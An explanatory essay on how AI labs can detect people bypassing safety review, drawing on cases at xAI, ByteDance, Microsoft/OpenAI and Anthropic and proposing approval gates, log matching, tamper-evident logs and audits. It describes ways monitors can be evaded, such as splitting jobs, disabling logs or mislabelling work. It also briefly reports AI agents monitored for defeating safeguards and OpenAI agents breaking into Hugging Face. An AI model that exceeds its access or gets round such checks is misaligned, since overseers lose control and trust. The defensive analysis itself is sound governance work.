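Lab staff now delegate much of their technical work to AI agents. A researcher describes a goal, and the agent writes the code, starts the experiment and reports the results. A researcher could therefore carry out a fairly large project without involving any colleague who might report it. Hwang Woo-suk, by contrast, needed a laboratory full of people to work with human eggs, and one of them eventually went to the press.

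However, a researcher who delegates to an agent would leave more written evidence. Details of Halford's experiments came to light because he had discussed them in emails. A researcher using an agent has to give it instructions, and the lab can store those along with everything the agent does. An instruction to keep a project away from the reviewers would be strong evidence that the researcher acted knowingly.

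Evasion would be harder to establish if the instruction were vaguer. For example, a researcher might ask an agent to improve a model's test scores, and the agent might start a kind of training that needed approval. A researcher who doesn't know about the run has not evaded review, but one who finds out and lets it continue has. Investigators would need to establish whether and when the researcher read the agent's report.

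Delegating to agents also makes it harder to decide what counts as one experiment. An ethics committee approves a protocol that may guide a team for years, but an agent might try hundreds of variations overnight, changing its plan after each result. Reviewers could not realistically approve every variation, and if they approve only the general goal, the agent may drift well beyond what they intended. The log also has to connect each run to a responsible person, which is hard when agents start other agents or several employees share an agent.

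Labs have begun to monitor agents closely, mainly because the agents themselves may misbehave. OpenAI's new system scans a model's internal activity and passes possible problems to automated investigators, which look for unauthorised access, data theft, destructive behaviour and attempts to defeat safeguards. The company requires this monitoring for all reinforcement learning and testing with tools, for models at least as capable as one called Sol. For Astra, it covers all tool use. *Managing frontier AI risk*, which OpenAI published in November 2026, describes separate protections for research, internal use and public release.

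The investigators do not look for missing approvals. An agent could follow a researcher's instructions exactly, use only systems it was entitled to use, and complete an experiment that no reviewer had seen. To catch this, the monitoring system would also need a record of what the reviewers had approved. Monitoring also adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of the activity it covers, so labs will be tempted to exempt work they consider low-risk. An employee could then avoid both the reviewers and the monitors by describing an experiment as low-risk.

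## Has anyone bypassed safety review at an AI company?

Yes, but few cases are public, and outsiders can confirm only parts of them. In 2025, xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, twice blamed its chatbot's behaviour on unauthorised changes. Former directors and executives of OpenAI have said that a model test went ahead without clearance, and that the chief executive made incorrect statements about which reviews had taken place or were necessary. None of these cases involves a researcher who secretly ran an unapproved experiment.

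### xAI's unapproved instructions

A chatbot receives a system prompt, a set of standing instructions from the company, along with each user's message. Editing the prompt takes minutes, requires no new training, and can affect every user at once. An employee with the right access can therefore change a product far more easily than release a new model.

At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May 2025, someone changed the system prompt of Grok, xAI's chatbot, which answers questions publicly on the social network X. The new text directed Grok to give a particular response on a political topic. Grok then began bringing up the conspiracy theory of "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions, and users noticed within hours.

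In a statement the next day, which VentureBeat reproduced, xAI said the change had violated internal policies and that "our existing code review process for prompt changes was circumvented". By then the company had reversed the change, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk's xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for 'White Genocide' Glitches* (2025). xAI confirmed the breach less than two days after the edit, whereas confirmation took years in many of the medical cases.

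In a code review, a colleague checks a change before it goes live. Programmers use it mainly to catch mistakes, so it is narrower than a full safety review. But it may be the only check on a change to a chatbot's instructions before the public sees it.

xAI did not name the person responsible or explain how they got past the reviewers. An engineer might have been able to edit the live prompt directly, or a senior person might have told a colleague to skip the review. Tighter permissions would stop the engineer, but not an executive who can order someone else to make the change. The word "circumvented" suggests that the person knew about the review, which would make this evasion. But the word is the company's own, and xAI had an obvious interest in blaming an individual instead of its management.

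xAI had blamed an unauthorised change once before. In February 2025 Grok briefly censored sources critical of Musk and Donald Trump, as Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* recalls. Users found the instruction by getting Grok to display its system prompt, and xAI removed it after they complained. A senior engineer at the company wrote that an employee had thought the change would help and had not asked anyone. That employee may not have known that the change needed approval, in which case it was a mistake and not evasion. Either way, xAI knew by February that one person could rewrite Grok's instructions unchecked, and it had not fixed the problem by May.

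After the May incident, xAI promised to publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a website where programmers share code, so that anyone could comment on each change. It also promised to add checks to stop employees from editing the prompt without review, and to set up a team to watch around the clock for bad answers that its automated systems missed.

xAI did publish the prompts. That helps only if the posted text matches the text Grok actually receives, which readers cannot confirm directly. The other two promises concern internal procedures that outsiders cannot inspect, but a later incident casts doubt on the monitoring. In July 2025 Grok praised Hitler in public posts, and xAI said that the faulty update behind them had been live for 16 hours. A team watching around the clock should have caught it sooner. xAI did not call the July update unauthorised, so it was probably a bad change that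 staff made through normal channels. Stopping people from skipping review does not help if the reviewers approve a bad change.

### The ByteDance intern

Most of a lab's work happens before users see it, and tampering at that stage can stay private for longer. In October 2024 ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns TikTok, confirmed that it had dismissed an intern who had "maliciously interfered" with the training of AI models (Fortune, 2024). It had dismissed the intern in August but confirmed this only after posts about the incident spread on Chinese social media.

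ByteDance then sued the intern, a doctoral student surnamed Tian, in a Beijing court. TechNode (2024) reported that the company alleged Tian had tampered with a project's code in June and July because he was dissatisfied with how it allocated resources. ByteDance said this had disrupted one research project but no official products or other business. It sought 8 million yuan ($1.1 million) in damages and a public apology. Suing an intern for so much money is unusual in China, according to Insurance Journal's *China's ByteDance Seeks $1.1M in Damages From Ex-Intern in AI Breach Case* (2024).

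These are one side's claims in a lawsuit. The intern, Tian, was evidently a capable researcher. A paper based on work at ByteDance, with Tian as first author, won a prestigious prize at an AI conference that December, according to Shenzhen Daily's *Ex-intern sued by ByteDance wins top AI paper award* (2024).

If the allegations are true, this was sabotage rather than evasion of safety review. Tian would have been trying to damage colleagues' work, not to carry out research that reviewers might have refused. The case is still relevant because it suggests that even an intern can have enough access to interfere with model training. The same access might be enough to run an unapproved experiment. If the experiment left colleagues' work alone, it would be harder to notice than sabotage, which makes their training runs fail and so prompts them to look for a cause.

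### Microsoft's test in India

The best-known bypass involving OpenAI was apparently a decision by its partner, Microsoft. In 2021 the two companies set up procedures for a joint Deployment Safety Board to review powerful models before their first release. Microsoft (2023) described this board to the British government as a comprehensive check, created well before any law required one.

In late 2022 Microsoft tested a chatbot in its Bing search engine with users in India without the joint board's approval. The chatbot used an early version of GPT-4, which OpenAI released the following March. The fullest account is a New Yorker investigation by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz, published in April 2026 and based on more than 100 interviews and internal documents. According to the Indian news outlet Madhyamam's summary of the investigation, Microsoft ran the test against OpenAI's advice.

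Users in India noticed the chatbot's faults long before anyone outside the companies knew about the missing approval. Windows Central's *Microsoft rolled out its deranged Bing Chat AI in India* found that the chatbot, code-named Sydney, was already causing problems in November 2022. It became widely known the following February, when it told a New York Times columnist that it was in love with him (Fortune, 2023). But the users in India could not tell which model they were talking to or whether a safety board had cleared it.

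OpenAI's board learned about the test by chance, when an employee pulled aside Tasha McCauley, a director, as she was leaving a board meeting and asked whether she knew about "the breach" in India. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had spent many hours briefing the directors without mentioning it, according to a New Yorker passage quoted by the blogger thezvi in *OpenAI #16*. Jacob Hilton, then a researcher at OpenAI, told the magazine that the missing review "just was kind of completely ignored".

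Madhyamam's summary adds that OpenAI's leadership did not know of the test at the time. Altman may have had no chance to stop it before it began. But that would not explain his silence at the meeting, when an ordinary employee already knew enough to call the test a breach.

Microsoft's explanations changed. In 2023 a spokesperson told Semafor that the company had begun testing a chat feature "based on earlier models in India in late 2020". The statement may have been accurate, but it did not mention GPT-4. When the claim about the missing approval became public, Microsoft spokesman Frank Shaw denied it, but the company later confirmed it. Microsoft had helped create the safety board, so it knew the rule, but the people who launched the Bing test may not have. Without evidence of what they knew, it is hard to say who, if anyone, knowingly evaded review.

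Rosie Campbell, a former OpenAI employee, testified in 2026 that the test was low-risk but set a bad precedent, according to TechCrunch's *Elon Musk's lawsuit is putting OpenAI's safety record under the microscope*. Her concern is reasonable, because if a partner can skip the review of a fairly safe model without consequences, its staff have less reason to wait for approval of a dangerous one.

### What Altman said about approvals

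In the winter of 2022 Altman told OpenAI's directors that the joint safety board had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4. Helen Toner, one of the directors, asked for the documents and found that the safety board had approved only one. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman* takes this account from a book by Keach Hagey, a Wall Street Journal reporter.

Toner's request was a simple version of the check that exposed Joachim Boldt's missing ethics approvals. It worked because the safety board kept records and a director was entitled to see them. It does not show whether Altman misled the directors on purpose or confused what was approved with what was planned. The discrepancy alone also does not prove that anyone evaded review, because OpenAI would have to have gone ahead with the other two enhancements.

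A similar dispute arose in 2023 over GPT-4 Turbo, a later version of the model. Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, kept a screenshot of a message in which Altman indicated that the legal team thought the model did not need review by the joint safety board. OpenAI's lead lawyer contradicted this, according to Windows Central's *Sam Altman's ouster as OpenAI CEO was reportedly a cocktail of deception*, which draws on the Wall Street Journal's reporting.

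Murati repeated the claim under oath in a video deposition shown in court in Oakland, California, in May 2026. *Under Threat of Perjury* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that a lawyer asked whether she believed Altman had been telling the truth when he said this, and she answered "no". AI Directory, a less established source, adds that Murati had checked with Jason Kwon, an OpenAI executive and lawyer, and then sent the model through the safety board anyway. If so, the episode was at most an attempt to bypass the review of GPT-4 Turbo, and it failed because Murati checked with Kwon, the supposed source of the exemption.

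Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, included the episode in a 52-page memo to the company's independent directors. In his October 2025 deposition, he said that he had relied on Murati's account, had not spoken to Kwon about it and did not know whether GPT-4 Turbo had gone through the safety board. His memo therefore does not independently corroborate her account.

Altman told the court on 12 May 2026, "I was not trying to deceive the board," and called himself honest and trustworthy, according to MEXC's *Altman denies deception as Musk trial puts OpenAI's future on the line* (2026). That answer doesn't address what he told Murati. He could have misunderstood the lawyers' advice, in which case his message to her was wrong but not dishonest.

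Some of the people involved also had reasons to be hostile. Musk had brought the lawsuit, and Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About 'Hair-Raising' OpenAI Chat With Musk* reports OpenAI's argument that he was mainly trying to undermine a competitor. Murati now runs her own AI company. However, her screenshot predates both the lawsuit and her company, so it is stronger evidence than later recollections.

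The India test was one of the warning signs that led the directors to dismiss Altman in November 2023, according to TechCrunch. They accused him of not being "consistently candid" with them, but reinstated him within days after staff and Microsoft protested. A law firm then investigated the dismissal. OpenAI did not publish the firm's report, so none of these episodes has an official finding comparable to one from a university inquiry.

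Unlike an engineer who hides an experiment, a chief executive can avoid a safety review by telling staff that none is necessary. Most employees will take his word for it, and there may be no decision on record for directors to question, as there would be if he openly overruled a review. Murati was senior enough to check with the legal department, but a junior engineer would have needed unusual confidence to do the same.

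### Shortfalls that labs and watchdogs have reported

Labs have also disclosed breaches of their own rules, though nothing suggests that staff broke them knowingly. Anthropic reviewed its compliance after the first year of its Responsible Scaling Policy and listed several shortfalls, in a passage that ConductAtlas reproduces. The policy required a round of tests every three months, and the company had finished one round three days late.

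Some of the other shortfalls were more serious. Some tests lacked basic techniques for bringing out a model's full ability, such as letting it reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. Without these techniques, a test can make a dangerous model look safe. In one area, Anthropic had also not designed its tests to provide the safety margin its policy required. Only someone who understood the tests could have noticed that they were too weak, whereas a missed deadline is easy to spot from a calendar.

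In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed a much longer lapse. Its classifiers, programs that screen conversations, are meant to block requests for help with biological weapons, but from May 2025 to April 2026 they did not run on any traffic on the platforms where contractors test its models and give feedback. About 50,000 people had access and generated around 133 million exchanges, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The lapse may have been a simple configuration error, but it lasted 11 months at a company that pays close attention to such risks, probably because a missing filter, unlike one that blocks too much, causes no fault that contractors would readily notice.

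Self-reports can mislead readers about which companies break their rules most, because a lab that examines itself closely and publishes the results will appear to have more failures than one that never looks. Anthropic's disclosures are useful evidence of how reviews and safeguards fail, but they do not show that Anthropic complies less than its competitors.

Outsiders can sometimes find a breach by comparing a company's promises with what it has published. In September 2026 a watchdog group, the Midas Project, alleged that OpenAI had released its Astra models without publishing risk assessments it had promised. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* that the missing assessments included one for "loss of control", the danger that a model escapes human oversight.

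The omission could be illegal under California's SB 53, but a campaign group's allegation does not establish that. If the allegation is right, the failure was the company's rather than one employee's. The comparison also works only for documents that a company has promised to publish.

### Why the known cases are mostly visible ones

Users quickly noticed the changes to Grok because its public posts changed. The problem in India took longer to expose, since users saw the strange behaviour but only insiders knew the approval was missing. Anthropic's missing filters affected tens of thousands of people without obvious symptoms, and the gap lasted almost a year. An unapproved experiment on a lab's own computers might affect nobody outside the team, so it could easily stay hidden even longer.

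The lack of publicly known secret experiments is therefore weak evidence that such experiments are rare. If the public hears about one in every 20, and ten have taken place, there is about a 60% chance (0.95<sup>10</sup>) that it has heard of none. The true chance of exposure is unknown and could be lower. Labs can dismiss someone quietly, as ByteDance did at first, and staff may hesitate to speak up, particularly after OpenAI dismissed safety researchers in 2026 over an alleged "breach of trust". The researchers said the dismissals would make others afraid to raise concerns, according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*.

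The record is also too short to show whether employees or executives bypass review more often. Executives' decisions are recorded in board papers and attract lawsuits, and Musk's case against OpenAI made private messages and sworn testimony public. Few people would pay for a lawsuit over an engineer skipping a form, so bypasses by employees are less likely to become public.

These cases do show that people can bypass review at companies with formal procedures, and that a direct question can expose it. Toner asked for the approvals, and Murati asked a lawyer whether the exemption existed. Both had the rank to get an answer and already knew which approval to ask about, but people can't ask about an experiment they have never heard of.

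## How can a lab make bypasses visible?

A lab's computing logs record which jobs ran, and its safety reviewers' files record which work they approved. An unapproved experiment can be spotted only if someone compares the two. The lab can do this before a job starts, by refusing to run anything without an approval, or afterwards, by searching for jobs that have none.

Labs have published more about preventing theft than about finding unreviewed work. A 2024 report by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues, mostly at the research institute RAND, is a common reference on protecting model weights. It identifies 38 ways to attack the weights and defines five security levels, according to *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by Irregular, one co-author's company. In *Security*, an undated talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, the speaker estimated that most frontier labs had just finished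 the second level and were approaching the third, which covers insider threats.

Controls against theft often help with research review, because both problems involve insiders misusing access their jobs give them. But these controls have limits. In May 2025 Anthropic excluded "sophisticated insiders" from the threats its security standard at the time had to withstand. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) notes that leading developers have admitted they cannot yet defend against such people, such as an employee working with a foreign intelligence service. Someone who only wants to skip a review should be easier to catch, since they usually work alone and use the lab's computers under their own name.

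### Approvals that staff can check

Only the reviewers should be able to create an approval. They would record it in a database they control, with a number, a responsible person, the exact model version, the permitted activities, any limits on computing power, users or internet access, and an expiry date. The engineer would pass on only the number. A colleague checking whether the work is approved would look up the number instead of trusting a letter or message that the engineer supplied.

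A lookup exposes forged and invented approvals. He Jiankui's forged document and Joachim Boldt's one-sentence claims of approval worked because readers had no quick way to check with the committee. A lookup also exposes a reused approval if the entry says specifically what work was approved. The Marseille institute's number 09-022 was genuine, but an entry saying that it covered stored stool samples would have shown readers that it did not cover taking blood.

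The reviewers should also record each decision that a project needs no review. When Sam Altman indicated that GPT-4 Turbo was exempt, Mira Murati reportedly had to ask a lawyer whether that was true. With a record of exemptions, a junior engineer could have found the answer without challenging the chief executive.

A lookup does not catch an engineer who never applies or who misled the reviewers about the project, and it only helps if somebody does it. Most of the extra work falls on the reviewers, who have to write limits that others can check, such as "test this model without internet access until 30 June" instead of "safety research". For secret projects, the database could show most staff only that the number is valid, who is responsible and when it expires.

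### Permission to run and release

When an engineer submits a training job, the program that assigns chips can require an approval number, check it against the reviewers' database, and refuse the job if the number is missing, has expired or belongs to a different model. This stops an engineer who never applied for approval from simply starting work on the lab's own cluster.

A release gate is a program that puts a model into service only if the model's weights match the version the reviewers assessed. It checks this by computing a fingerprint of the weights, a short string that changes if the weights do. An employee could then no longer use a safety report about an earlier version to release a changed model.

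Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, a public list of safety goals, describes a prototype that checks whether the outputs of the company's live systems come from a particular set of weights. Anthropic built it to detect attackers who tamper with a model after training, but the same check could reveal that a service is running a model the reviewers never approved. While building the prototype, the company began digitally signing all its internal token traffic, the text fragments that its models read and write. By October 2026, the signatures had caught one fault, which was harmless.

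An approval gate on training jobs would not have stopped the person who rewrote Grok's instructions in May 2025, because that change involved no training. Changes to instructions, filters and user permissions therefore need their own gates. An engineer can still avoid the lab's gates by working on a rented server, or get through one by entering the number of a broad approval granted to a colleague.

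Gates can also block urgent work. If a fault is harming users at night, engineers need to fix it without waiting for the reviewers. An emergency route could let engineers act once they have given a reason. It would alert the reviewers immediately and require a review the next day.

Anthropic has described a similar compromise for new models. Under a goal it retired in October 2026, the Responsible Scaling Officer could, and usually would, allow temporary internal use before staff had finished auditing a model's behaviour. Anthropic's *Previous goals* adds the condition that staff complete the audit and seek another approval within "a reasonable period of time". Someone has to decide when that period ends, and a busy team may not raise the question. A provisional approval with a fixed expiry date would lapse unless the team returned to the reviewers.

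### A second person's consent

Someone with a valid approval can still use their access for something it doesn't cover. Banks and nuclear forces have long required two people for critical steps, and a lab's software can apply the same rule by holding an action until a second employee confirms it with their own credentials.

Anthropic requires two people to authorise access to model weights, as it explained in *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) when it released Claude Opus 4. Under plans Anthropic published in October 2024, an engineer would have to state a reason, use a hardware security device and get another employee's approval before receiving temporary access with as few permissions as possible. OpenAI requires more than one person to approve changes to critical infrastructure.

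A rule that requires a second person's consent stops a lone employee only if software enforces it. xAI had a review process for changes to Grok's instructions, and someone got round it. The second person may also be a friend or a subordinate, or may be too busy to read the request. Suppose a lab requires consent for 200 actions a day and a proper check takes five minutes. The checks would take almost 17 hours of staff time a day, and people would soon approve requests without reading them. Limiting the rule to the 20 most sensitive actions would cut this to less than two hours.

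The software could pick the second person at random from outside the engineer's team and show them the approval entry. That person would then check whether the reviewers allowed the action, as well as whether the code works.

*AI Security Priorities* (2026) notes that the RAND report prioritized reducing the number of people with access to sensitive systems. Restricting access leaves fewer people who could bypass review, but also fewer colleagues who might notice a bypass. A lab could limit who can use a model while letting many more people see which projects have approval to use it.

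### Matching records against approvals

A lab can use record matching to look for work that got past the gates or never reached one. Every night, a program could search the reviewers' database for an approval covering each entry in the logs of computing jobs, data access and releases. The computing log would reveal an unapproved training run, the data log would show who had opened a restricted dataset, and the release log would show that a trial for ten users had grown to a thousand.

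The closest public plan is Anthropic's "eyes on everything" goal. By 1 January 2027, Anthropic aims to have central records of all its critical AI development activities and to use AI to search them for security threats and "concerning behavior by insiders", whether human or AI. The published goal does not mention comparing the records with a list of approvals. That should be a fairly small addition once the records are in one place, provided the approvals are machine-readable.

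The main difficulty is the number of innocent mismatches. Suppose a lab runs 50,000 jobs a month, and 1% of them lack a matching approval for harmless reasons. Someone may have mistyped a number, restarted a job the day after its approval expired, or run a routine test that nobody had registered. The program would produce 500 false alerts a month, and reviewers would have to pick out any real bypass from among them. If each alert takes 20 minutes to settle, the work would occupy about one full-time employee.

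The lab could instead check only the 1,000 most sensitive jobs, such as those that train its strongest models. At the same 1% rate, they would produce about 10 alerts, which one person could resolve in a morning. But nobody would notice a bypass among the other 49,000 jobs. A compromise is to resolve every alert from the sensitive jobs and a random tenth of the alerts from the others.

| Alerts that staff settle | Innocent alerts a month | Hours of work | Chance of finding one unapproved job outside the sensitive 1,000 |
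|---|---|---|---|
| All | 500 | 167 | 100% |
| Sensitive jobs only | 10 | 3 | 0% |
| Sensitive jobs and a random tenth of the rest | 59 | 20 | 10% |

The last column assumes that staff recognise a bypass when they read the alert. The random checks have only a 10% chance of picking any single job, but if an engineer runs one unapproved job a month for a year, the chance of picking at least one of the twelve is about 72%.

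Preventing innocent alerts is better than hiring more people to read them. If the gate rejected mistyped and expired numbers when engineers entered them, and innocent mismatches fell to 0.1%, the lab could check all 50,000 jobs and get about 50 innocent alerts. An AI model could also sort the alerts before staff read them. If it dismissed 90% of the 500 innocent ones, staff would again have about 50 to read, but if it also dismissed 20% of the real bypasses, staff would miss those.

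Software can identify sensitive jobs from the model, the data and the number of chips, so the lab should not rely on engineers' own descriptions. The software should also add up each person's jobs, because someone who knows the cut-off could split a large experiment into small ones that each fall below it.

An unapproved job may carry a valid approval number, so the program also has to compare the job's details with the approval. If the reviewers approved 1,000 chip-hours of testing and the log shows 9,000 chip-hours of training under that number, someone should ask why. Staff could look for work done outside the lab by comparing approvals with cloud invoices and partner contracts, although these would not reveal an experiment that an employee paid for privately.

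Monitoring can damage trust. Researchers who feel under suspicion may leave, or stop discussing half-formed ideas where the company can read them. Monitoring records could also help a manager identify an employee who reported a safety problem. Searching for "concerning behavior" carries more of this risk than searching for missing approvals, because the phrase could cover almost anything a manager dislikes.

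A lab can reduce the damage by matching only records of work and leaving out private messages. It should tell staff what it collects, apply the same checks to executives, and log every search of the records. The first response to an alert should be a polite question, since 500 of the 501 alerts in the example have an innocent explanation.

### When administrators control the logs

An engineer who runs the logging system could delete the evidence of their own experiment. The simplest protection is to copy each entry within seconds to a second store, run by a different team, where nobody can edit or delete it. OpenAI's guidelines of September 2026 would require tamper-proof storage for many of its AI agents' records.

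A lab can also chain the entries together. If *e<sub>n</sub>* is the newest entry and *H* is the function that computes fingerprints, then the new fingerprint is

*h<sub>n</sub>* = *H*(*h<sub>n−1</sub>*, *e<sub>n</sub>*)

Each fingerprint depends on the previous one, so changing an old entry changes every fingerprint after it. An administrator with full control could still recompute the whole chain. To make this detectable, the system would send the latest fingerprint every hour to someone outside the administrators' control, such as an auditor, who could later compare it with the chain.

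Neither method helps if an administrator switches the log off before starting a job. The lab would then need a second record, such as the hardware's own meters. For example, 10,000 chips provide 240,000 chip-hours a day. If the logs account for 221,000 hours of work and the meters show 14,000 idle hours, 5,000 hours are unaccounted for. Investigators used similar arithmetic to expose Atsunori Kamiya's missing mice. The comparison would miss a small job, because meters are never perfectly accurate.

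Copying and chaining logs is fairly cheap. The bigger drawback is the security risk, because a detailed history of the lab's research, kept in one place, would be valuable to a thief. The people who can search that history should not be the ones who administer the cluster.

### Random audits and test submissions

Software can confirm that a change carries the label "routine", but usually a person has to decide whether the label is accurate. An auditor could draw a random sample of changes that supposedly needed no review, read the code and ask the engineers what they did. This is one of the few ways to catch mislabelled work before it causes a problem. However, it takes experts' time and, as with university studies, a modest sample will probably miss a lone evader.

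An audit that finds nothing can also be hard to justify. Anthropic checked whether a representative sample of the data and rewards used in later training fit the principles it has published for its models. The process found nothing that existing reviews had missed, so Anthropic stopped running it routinely. A later check on another sample also found nothing.

A lab cannot judge an audit for deliberate evasion only by the number of bypasses it finds. Few people evade review in any given month, so even a perfect audit will usually find nothing. The audit may also deter people who would otherwise try. It is still reasonable to drop a check that only duplicates others.

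A lab can better judge how often it catches bypasses by planting some. With the auditors' permission, a trusted employee could start a harmless job without approval, and the auditors would record whether anyone noticed and how long it took. If a lab plants 20 such jobs in a year and staff notice 12, the estimated detection rate is 60%, though with so few tests the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 36% to 81%. Nobody can calculate this rate from known cases alone. The estimate is probably too high, since a real evader may hide the work more carefully than a tester does.

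Auditors could also send the reviewers a dangerous proposal that sounds harmless, as the GAO did with its invented medical device. Sending a forbidden test question through each platform every day would have shortened the 11-month lapse in Anthropic's biological-weapons filters, because the question would have gone unblocked on the first day.

Anthropic's 2024 plans included simulated insider attacks and fake model weights that serve as bait. Hardly anyone has an honest reason to open fake weights, so an alert that someone had opened them would rarely be false. But bait is better at catching thieves than people who avoid review, because people avoiding review usually work with a model they are allowed to use.

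Planted tests can embarrass colleagues. A lab should tell everyone in advance that tests will happen, without saying when, and should not punish individuals who miss one. Otherwise, reviewers may start to treat every unusual proposal as a trap.

### An internal audit team

The people who run these checks must not depend on the people they check. Schuett (2023), in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, proposes that labs adopt the Three Lines Model, which other large companies use, especially banks. The first line is the teams that build and run the product and are responsible for its risks. The second line, which in a lab would include the safety reviewers, helps and challenges those teams. The third line is internal audit, which examines the work of both and reports to the board of directors instead of senior management.

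Reporting to the board matters because non-executive directors work part-time and learn most of what they know from the executives they oversee. At OpenAI, Helen Toner learned what the joint safety board had actually approved only because she asked for the documents. An audit team could make such requests routinely. Schuett suggests that auditors attend meetings, interview staff and read documents to find out whether a lab follows its safety framework. These checks matter most when a pause would be expensive, because the people involved then have a strong incentive to conclude that their safeguards are adequate.

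*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) sets out what auditors could examine: a model's behaviour, the technical systems around it (including access controls and logs), or the company's decision-making (including release gates and the power to override them). Audits of decision-making are the cheapest because they rely mainly on interviews and documents, but they can be falsely reassuring. The credit-reporting company Equifax had written procedures for managing risks and incidents, yet in 2017 attackers broke in through known flaws that it had not fixed. To find out whether a lab's gate works, an auditor should therefore read the policy and also try to get an unapproved job through the gate.

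Companies usually audit high-risk areas once a year and low-risk ones every two or three years. Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that major AI models appear about every 110 days, so three could come out between annual audits. They would reserve quarterly audits, which would take staff away from safety work, for the most dangerous areas or the aftermath of an incident. They suggest an unscheduled review, reporting within six to eight weeks, if a team releases something without the required approval. For faster detection they recommend continuous auditing, in which software examines records in near real time. Nightly record matching would be a simple form of this. Continuous auditing needs a large initial investment, specialist staff and someone to oversee the software.

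An in-house audit team can see secret material without it leaving the company, but outsiders may suspect the team of going easy on its employer. An outside firm looks more independent, but it knows less about the lab's systems and is another place secrets could leak from. Gomez and colleagues favour a mixture, in which an internal chief auditor brings in outside specialists and decides who sees what. They also warn against letting staff audit controls they recently helped design.

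Schuett acknowledges that internal audit has weaknesses. It can delay releases by weeks or months if auditors find a flawed risk assessment. Few people understand both auditing and frontier AI, so labs would have to train auditors in AI and AI specialists in auditing. Senior managers also find informal ways to influence auditors, even those who do not report to them. The board can make this harder by setting the audit team's budget and deciding whether to dismiss its head.

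Schuett concluded from public information that none of the frontier developers seemed to have an internal audit function. In December 2025, Gomez and colleagues still found little evidence that anyone was checking labs' governance or their compliance with their own frameworks. Anthropic does commit in its policy to regular internal reviews of how it applies the policy and, about once a year, an outside review of whether it followed the main procedures. The outside review is well suited to finding skipped steps, but the main procedures concern Anthropic's Risk Reports, so it may not cover an engineer's ordinary experiment.

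### When executives overrule the reviewers

No software can fully prevent a chief executive from ordering an administrator to open the gate, but a lab can make it hard to do so secretly. The system could require a named executive to enter a reason for every override, and it could automatically send the entry to the board and the auditors. Changing the gate itself should require a second person's consent and trigger the same notice. An executive could still overrule the reviewers, but could not easily tell the directors later that the reviewers had agreed.

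Anthropic's policy includes part of this design. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether a Risk Report is adequate. They must then send their decision to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, along with the report and the criticism it received from staff. Directors can therefore see objections that the executives rejected.

For the most capable models, Anthropic goes further and recommends that all developers restrict the ability of every employee, "up to and including the company's CEO", to get round the rules on internal use. Anthropic says it cannot commit to following such industry-wide recommendations on its own. This recommendation also concerns how people use models, which only partly overlaps with safety review.

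Visibility does not help if the directors see an override and accept it. They may agree with the executive or fear losing a race with a competitor. The override is then the lab's decision, which regulators or the public may dispute, but the directors can no longer claim they did not know about it.

### Keeping review quick

Every control adds work, and people who find review too slow may avoid it. William Halford called the official system a "quagmire", and almost half the scientists in the survey by Bain, Ebuenyi and Noubiap named bureaucracy as a major obstacle to ethics approval. Neither proves that bureaucracy caused anyone to evade review, since people who break a rule often blame the rule. But if an experiment at an AI lab takes an afternoon and its approval takes two weeks, an engineer has a strong reason to call the work routine.

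Burdensome rules can also lower the quality of checks. In 2024 Anthropic extended the interval between model tests from three months to six, partly because the shorter interval risked rushed, poorer tests. It concluded that it needed more flexible rules and better compliance tracking. A lab that relaxes a rule after failing to meet it could easily be making excuses, so better tracking matters as much as flexibility.

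A lab could match the speed of review to the risk. An engineer who wants to run a small, offline test on a weak model would fill in a short form and get an approval number within minutes. Software would enforce the test's limits, and auditors would check a random sample of the forms. One reviewer could decide on moderately risky work within a day, and a full panel would consider only the most dangerous projects. If the reviewers miss a deadline, the request should go to someone more senior rather than count as approved, because otherwise anyone could get a project through by waiting until the reviewers were busy.

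If review were quick, honest people would have little reason to avoid it. Fewer jobs would lack approval, and each one that did would deserve closer attention. Quick review would not have changed Halford's or He Jiankui's mind, since any competent committee would have refused what they wanted to do.

Amnesty for prompt self-reporting also helps make bypasses visible. An employee who realises that they missed a review could stop the work, report the lapse within, say, ten days and face no punishment. In American aviation, pilots who report a breach of the rules to a confidential system run by NASA within ten days can usually avoid a penalty, unless the breach was deliberate or involved a crime or an accident.

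An amnesty for self-reported bypasses could encourage people to run experiments first and ask for forgiveness later. A lab could limit this by excluding deliberate breaches and repeat offenders, and by barring anyone from using the results until reviewers had approved the work, so that skipping review would save no time. The amnesty would also have to end once an auditor had asked about the job, or people would wait to see whether anyone noticed before reporting it.

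An amnesty limited to accidents gives someone who knowingly evaded review no reason to confess, but it could still cover people who helped, such as a colleague who set up the servers or analysed the results before learning that the project had no approval. Karolinska Institutet held Karl-Henrik Grinnemo responsible for misconduct as a co-author of a paper even though he had helped to expose its problems. A lab that promised to protect colleagues who report promptly would give them a reason to come forward while the experiment was still running.

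## Who outside the chain of command should be able to see and report a bypass?

Staff should be able to report a bypass to the lab's directors and to a government regulator without going through management, and an outside evaluator should be able to check the lab's records. A promise to protect colleagues who report promptly does little if their reports go to the person who skipped the review.

### When managers already know

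A senior person can defeat most internal controls without technical tricks. A research director who starts an unapproved experiment may supervise the people who would investigate it, and may also be the manager that a worried engineer is supposed to report it to.

Managers can also receive an accurate warning and fail to act on it. Months before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, two employees emailed top executives to warn that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives replied that the tests had to proceed as quickly as possible so that the models could be released on time. The employees said OpenAI added no security measures. The New York Times, which had seen the messages, reported this in September 2026, and Business Standard carried the article as *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security*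 (2026).

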